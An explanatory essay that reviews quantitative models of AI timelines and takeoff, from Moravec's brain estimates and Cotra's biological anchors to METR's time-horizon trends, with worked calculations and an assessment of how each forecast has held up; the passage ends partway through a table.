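# Models of AI Timelines and Takeoff: How They Work, How They Have Fared and How to Improve Them

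## What do models of AI timelines and takeoff try to predict?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing almost any remote job as well as a human professional. Takeoff is the progress from one such level to a much higher one, and most of the debate about it is over how long it will take. The two questions are separate, because AI that matches the best human researchers in 2030 might go far beyond them within months or need another twenty years. Since 2020, a small group of researchers has built quantitative models to forecast both.

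There is no agreed definition of where takeoff starts and ends. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures it from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with a median estimate of about three years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI, which is roughly where Davidson's period ends. Davidson's best guess for takeoff by Bostrom's definition is under a year. His summary of the report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), also separates capabilities from impact. He expected AI to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but thought that businesses would need about ten to put it to work across the economy, assuming that AI does what people want of it.

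A model uses equations to calculate an output from explicit inputs, so anyone can change an input and recompute the output. A scenario narrates one course of events in detail. One example is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025 alongside numerical models. A survey collects predicted dates from many people. An expert's judgement is one person's weighing of the arguments, with no equations for others to check. Models also depend on judgement. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 models, takes only some of its inputs from data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

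### The milestones

The models predict different things. Economics-based models estimate the share of tasks that AI can do, while the AI Futures Project tracks the stages by which AI takes over the work of an AI company. One of these stages, the superhuman coder, comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the AI 2027 models.

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | An impact on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution |
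| 20% or 100% task automation | AI that could profitably take over that share of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) after at most a year of adjustment, with enough computing power to run all the copies needed |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | On 5% of a company's computing budget, 30 times as many AI agents as the company has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
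| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can do all of a company's AI research, making its human researchers unnecessary |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

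A SAR takes over the coding, as an AC does, but it also has research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from their results.

The same name can refer to different targets. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the companion model by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), a SAR had to match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies. The AI Futures Project dropped both factors of 30 in December 2025, so its newer SAR only has to match the best human researcher. It also replaced the SC with the less demanding AC as its headline coding milestone. An SC date from 2025 is therefore for a harder target than an AC date from 2026.

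### How much the definition matters

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question defines the event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and that forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

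The answers to the questions about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Both questions asked what would be feasible, regardless of what anyone chose to adopt. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some people may have counted physical work for one question but not the other, or read "automatable" as "automated".

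New evidence moved the dates less than the difference between the two wordings did. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that year, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both shifts are large for a single year.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would have certain probabilities of being reached. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. The AI Futures Project takes such effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject, which seems fair.

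Some of the sensitivity to definitions probably reflects real differences between the targets. At three AI conferences in 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a median expectation of 25 years until AI could automate 90% of human tasks and 50 years until it could automate 99%. The last few tasks may be the hardest. Anyone building a model at least has to choose a target before calculating, but readers still have to check which one was chosen.

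### The quantities in the models

Effective compute is the computation that goes into training an AI system, multiplied by software efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computation yields relative to a base year. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves what ten achieved in 2020, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ in 2020 terms. Davidson splits the quantity for the largest training run into three factors:

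effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute grows about 3.2 times per year (half an order of magnitude), that increase takes eight years, not counting any speedup from AI helping with the work.

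An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a particular kind of work, so an estimate is only meaningful if it specifies the work. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, its director Daniel Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, meaning that engineers finish two weeks' coding in one. The same update cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall software progress only fivefold, because experiments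 would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AI Futures Project's update put the frontier at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. In the project's model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

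Most of the models use Monte Carlo simulation to represent uncertainty. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value, then runs the model many times with inputs drawn from those distributions to get a distribution of results. In Davidson's simulation, takeoff took less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs, less than 2.9 years in 50% and less than 12.5 years in 90%. The median can differ from the result of running the model with best-guess inputs, which was about five years for Davidson's model.

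### The main models and their authors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report set the pattern for much of the later work. Davidson's semi-informative priors report came a year later, followed by the 2023 report on his Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI built an economic model called GATE. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is about AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. The most recent work is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a response to the AI Futures Model. The results below for biological anchors and semi-informative priors draw on a literature review by Epoch, and the result for GATE draws on the AI Futures Project.

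| Model | Author and year | Target | Method | Headline result at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Computation needed for training, estimated from the human brain | Median 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson, 2021 | AGI | Base rates, with little knowledge of AI itself | Median after 2100 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Davidson, 2023 | 20% to 100% task automation | Effective compute plus an economic model of research and automation | Median takeoff about 3 years; median AGI date 2043 |
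| GATE | Epoch AI, 2025 | AGI | Effective compute within a model of the economy | 2034 with median inputs |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025 | SC | Trend in time horizons; separately, a research benchmark plus the gaps left after it | Medians 2027 and 2028 (Lifland's inputs) |
| AI 2027 takeoff model | Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | SC to ASI | Human-only research time, divided by AI speed-up | Median about 1 year |
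| Software intelligence explosion | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Progress after AI automates AI research | Trends in software efficiency | A range of speeds and sizes, with no arrival date |
| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project, 2025 | AC, then SAR, TED-AI and ASI | Trend in time horizons, with automation of coding and research taste | Median AC late 2030; AC to ASI within a year in 26% of runs (Lifland's inputs) |
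| Simpler timelines model | METR, 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | Coding and research taste treated as one skill | About 2032 |

Even the headline results need some care. Where Epoch gives 2052 for biological anchors, the AI Futures Project gives 2050 and Davidson gives 2053.

Very few people write these models. Davidson wrote or co-wrote three of the nine, and Eli Lifland another three. Epoch's staff programmed the Full Takeoff Model and built GATE, and Kokotajlo drafted part of Davidson's summary. Agreement between two of these models is weaker evidence than agreement between models built independently, because the people who write them share data and ideas and comment on each other's drafts.

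Most of the people who build these models work at nonprofits. They publish reports, preprints and interactive websites, or post on forums such as LessWrong, where critics respond in the comments. None of the nine models first appeared in a journal. The 2023 survey was peer reviewed, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the researchers had answered the questions. With a similar delay, a forecast for 2027 would have been published close to the date it predicted.

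### What the model gives and what its author believes

A model's output, which its equations produce from chosen inputs, can differ from the modeler's all-things-considered forecast, which also accounts for what the model leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic reported both for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland's inputs gave medians of 2027 and 2028 from the two methods, but his own median was 2030, partly because he suspected the models had errors he had not found. Jurkovic's inputs gave 2027 from both methods, compared with a personal forecast of 2028. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own inputs into the second method and got 2032.

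Adjustments can move a forecast later or earlier. Lifland put the AC date about a year and a half later than the AI Futures Model's output, citing unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. These corrections are reasonable, but he made them by judgement, so no one can rerun them as they can the model.

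Newspapers have missed this distinction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that *The Guardian* and others compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, and that they attributed Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both then shortened their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

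Many of these forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. Davidson's guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence holds only if humanity does not choose to go slower, though he thinks it should. The AI Futures Project was unclear for a long time about whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its documents implied that they did, while some of its authors explicitly assumed none. Since mid-2026 its forecasts have described what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to step in should therefore expect later dates than the project publishes, even if they agree with every input. If a government does intervene and a milestone then fails to arrive on time, the miss alone will not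 show that the forecast was wrong.

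## How did forecasters get a date from the brain, computing power and base rates?

The oldest way to calculate a date for human-level AI is to estimate how much computing the brain does, then extend the trend in computer prices to find when a machine can match it. Few forecasters rely on that comparison now, but several newer models use parts of the method.

### Matching the brain's speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because researchers understood it better than the rest of the brain. By his count in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying these gives the brain's speed:

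100 × 1 million × 10 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ operations per second

Moravec revised his estimate several times before reaching that figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at a trillion operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could reach that speed in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected to need a supercomputer and another twenty years. He raised the estimate to 10 trillion for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, then to 100 trillion in the late 1990s, when he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030.

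The AI Futures Project lists Moravec's forecasts for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) as 2010, made in 1988, and 2040, made in 1999. Moravec himself gave later dates for the first forecast and an earlier date for the second, partly because he had different machines in mind. According to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Moravec expected in 1988 that leading supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, but that a $10,000 computer would not do so until 2020 or 2030.

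The 2010 date failed because nobody knew how to make computers think, even though several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s. Moravec had estimated what it takes to run a brain, which left out the work of finding or training the software.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000, and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates have not yet arrived, and they are close to what some forecasters expect today. The AI Futures Project calls the method's track record "surprisingly good" compared with what most people would probably have said at the time. That seems right about the dates, but the reasoning deserves less credit. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in 2023. The systems that make his date look plausible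 came from enormous training runs in data centres, which his calculation did not cover.

Kurzweil also expected computers to keep improving on the same trend for decades after they matched the brain. Yudkowsky recalls asking him in about 2004 why the trend would not speed up once AIs could do the research themselves. Kurzweil replied that the AIs' research was what would keep the trend on track. Later takeoff models use equations to address Yudkowsky's question.

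### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train an AI rather than to run one. She released her work as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". The report forecasts when a single project could afford to train a model whose many copies would together count as transformative AI.

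Cotra began by estimating how much computation such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but it is unclear what should count as its training. Candidates include a child's upbringing and the whole of evolution. Cotra used six such comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

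| Anchor | What it counts or assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network with the brain's processing power, learning from episodes of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
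| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report, since it could be anything from a second to decades.

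Some of the anchors needed bold assumptions. For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. The raw calculation for the lifetime anchor came to about 10²⁷ operations. She thought this was too low because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because it would have implied a good chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, would already be transformative.

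She then estimated when someone could pay for the computation:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- **Hardware prices.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
- **Spending.** After a rapid increase up to 2025, the largest training budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

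Combining all this gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overstated the chances in the next few years, when data or regulation might delay progress, and understated them in the long run, when researchers might have found a different way to build it.

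### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight. A rough version of it multiplies the operations a brain-sized network performs per second of experience by the number of training episodes and by the length of each episode. Yudkowsky quotes 10¹⁶ for the operations and 10¹³ for the episodes, and the middle of the horizon range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds:

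10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 3 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10³³ operations

That is a tenth of the anchor's median in the table. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and adjusted the results, so we shouldn't expect a rough product to match exactly.

To get a date from her median of 3 × 10³⁴, compare it with GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10²³ operations to train. The requirement is 300 billion times larger, or about 38 doublings. With a halving time of 2.5 years, algorithms contribute 0.4 doublings a year. Hardware prices contribute another 0.4 and spending 0.5:

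38 doublings ÷ 1.3 doublings per year ≈ 29 years, or 2049

This estimate leaves out the rapid growth before 2025 and the later limits, which would shift the date in opposite directions. It is still close to Cotra's median, and it shows how few numbers largely determine the date.

The choice of anchor affects the date less than one might expect. Going from the short-horizon requirement to the long-horizon one, which is 100,000 times larger, delays the date by about 13 years at this rate of growth. Faster growth shrinks the gap.

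### Why 2050 now looks late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast using a comparison by John Crox, who took measured growth rates from Epoch. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because each year the amount of computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

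Putting 10.7 into the rough calculation above gives 3.4 doublings a year and a date of 2031. Changing only the algorithmic rate gives 2035. Crox made the same kind of correction to Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which uses Cotra's anchors, and got 2030.

Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for an image benchmark. But algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, which means the computation needed halved roughly every eight months, so even without her adjustment her estimate would have been half the actual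 rate. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends heavily on the task, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

A better treatment of uncertainty might have helped. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risk, criticised the model for using fixed values instead of distributions for price and algorithmic trends. The wide spread across the anchors made the forecast look cautious, but the single value used for algorithmic progress delayed the predicted date by more than a decade.

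None of this confirms the anchors, because nobody will know how much computation AGI needs until someone has built it. A corrected date of about 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but those haven't been confirmed either.

Cotra soon revised her own forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short episodes might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within the year and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top experts across the board. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that March, Cotra, by then at METR, called her January forecasts for software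 engineering much too conservative. Her 2040 median now looks late too, though less so than 2050.

### Does the brain constrain the answer at all?

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay rejects the whole approach. It is a dialogue, and he invented most of the lines he gives to Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can graph available computing power but have no such graph for knowledge, and almost no idea how knowledge changes the requirement.

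He thinks biology does not fill the gap because brains and AI systems use computation so differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He sees no better reason to base a date on when computers match the brain's operations.

Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky thought a steady halving of the computing power needed could not represent a change of method. He argued that the same assumption, applied to the past, would mean that someone with the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. I think this is his best point, since some abilities were out of reach at any affordable scale until researchers found a new technique.

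Cotra's defenders replied that the calculation is a soft upper bound. By the time anyone can afford the brute-force method, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one, so a different method would mean an earlier date. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Yet he also thought 2050 was too late. He conceded "some justice" in the complaint that these positions are hard to reconcile, since an estimate that isn't an upper bound could as easily be too early as too late. He ended by making two separate claims, that the brain comparison carries almost no information and that his own view of AI implied shorter timelines.

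He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median fits it exactly, but Moravec's forecasts ranged from ten years to about forty. Fitting the rule also doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, because a thirty-year forecast made in 2000 may turn out to be about right.

So far, Yudkowsky looks closer to right on the date and Cotra on the mechanism. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050, which now looks likely, although he gave no probability distribution that could be scored. Cotra expected progress to come from scaling up computation and steadily improving algorithms, and it largely has. The main dispute is whether models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024, are the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks they are not, but some of his critics disagree. These models also make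 it hard to test the prediction that GPT-style models would level off, because today's systems combine scale with training methods that GPT-3 lacked.

### Starting from 70 years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew how long people had been trying to build it but little about AI itself. Epoch AI describes the basic model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success.

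The traditional starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Averaged over all those possibilities, the probability of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* failures, the probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials is therefore:

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 years of failure by 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Other ways of counting give different answers:

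| Start | Trial | Past failures | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | One year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| 1956 | Ten years | 7 | 1 | 11% |
| 1956 | One month | 840 | 120 | 12% |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | One year | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| 1956 | A fixed amount of research, if the next ten years hold as much as the past 70 | 70 | 70 | 50% |

Switching the trial length between months, years and decades barely changes the forecast after 70 years, but it would have changed it a great deal in 1956. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years, whereas a single ten-year trial gives 50%. In a discussion of the report on Open Philanthropy's behalf, Davidson pointed out that the unit stops mattering only once the rule implies that AGI would very probably have arrived already. He traced the problem to the rule's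 50% chance of success on the first trial, whatever its length.

His solution was to choose that first chance separately, by looking at how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded. The other inputs are the start date, the definition of a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of *f*, the formula becomes:

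1 − (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. If the chance in 1956 was 1 in 100, the estimate for the next ten years falls from 12% to 5.6%, and at 1 in 1,000 it falls below 1%. Davidson considered trials based on the number of researchers and the amount of computation as well as on calendar time. Faster growth in either means more trials per year, which can raise the estimate again.

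*Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) gives a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The 2036 figure looks low now, but it has not been proven wrong, and the method deliberately leaves out the evidence that makes it look low. It works better as a starting point to be adjusted for AI progress than as a finished forecast.

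### World output and human text

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, extrapolated the world economy instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Over that span growth has tended to speed up as the economy has grown, which in its simplest form means:

rate of change of output = *s* × output^(1 + *B*)

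If *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's median for that date was 2047. He took this impossible result as a sign that the economy might be unstable, not as a prediction about AI. Epoch left his work out of its comparison of timelines because he gave no explicit forecast. This kind of curve also doesn't explain why world growth has slowed since the 1960s.

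Epoch's Direct Approach, published in 2023, uses human writing as its benchmark instead of the brain. Scaling laws predict how closely a language model's probabilities will match human writing as training computation grows. The closer the match, the more text an ideal judge needs to tell the two apart. If each word fragment provides 0.001 units of evidence (measured in natural logarithms), reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 4,600 fragments. A model whose output passes for human over the length of a scientific paper could presumably do the work of writing one, so the computation needed to train it gives an upper bound on what automating research requires. It is an upper bound because an AI might automate research without being able to imitate people that well. The estimate also depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the data.

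Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI on research. The AI Futures Project dropped the brain-based requirement because it considered measured time horizons better evidence by 2025. Its model uses them to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. Forecasters in 2020 had no time-horizon trend to extend. Each new AI system now adds a measurement, while further work on nematodes would do little to settle the date. The modeller still has to decide, without a benchmark that settles the question, how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

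## How do newer models get a date from measured trends?

Newer forecasts take a measure of today's AI systems and extend its trend to the date when it reaches the level a milestone seems to require. This method needs a current value, a growth rate and a threshold. Since early 2025, the first two have usually come from METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI systems. In January 2026 it had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program to score the result. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks as fast as they can, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it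 used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

Each AI then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

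Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 56 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.73, so doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success. On this curve, the model's chance of success on tasks of nearly four hours is about 19%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on any single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of similar length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors also start each task without prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

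### The doubling time since March 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) gave METR's first estimate, that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025, the doubling seemed to be getting faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

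METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time |
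|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026, harder tasks | 3.6 months |

Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. For models since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131. For the same models, the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had already reported a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming problems.

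The growth rate is still more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and no version changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

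Horizons are hardest to measure near the top of the suite, where few tasks are left that the AI can't do. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the frontier would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and after Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess, though the harder tasks make the comparison loose.

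Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 had been timed with people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting past progress than for forecasting from 27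 hours, but nobody has enough tasks lasting weeks to check whether the relationship holds at that length.

### Tasks that need judgement

A program can score most of METR's tasks, but it can't tell whether a research direction was worth pursuing. METR's November update therefore added open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

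One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. A test on ordinary office work is consistent with this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

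Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is a strong objection to using METR's horizon to measure what AI can do inside a company, but a weaker objection to short timelines. If horizons on messy work are 33 times shorter but grow just as fast, they are five doublings behind, or about 18 months. Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will be longer.

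### From 27 hours to a work-year

With a constant doubling time *D*, the wait until the horizon reaches some target is:

wait = *D* × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current 27 hours. Reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take 22 months, until about October 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for the slower doubling time from March 2025.

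| 50% horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
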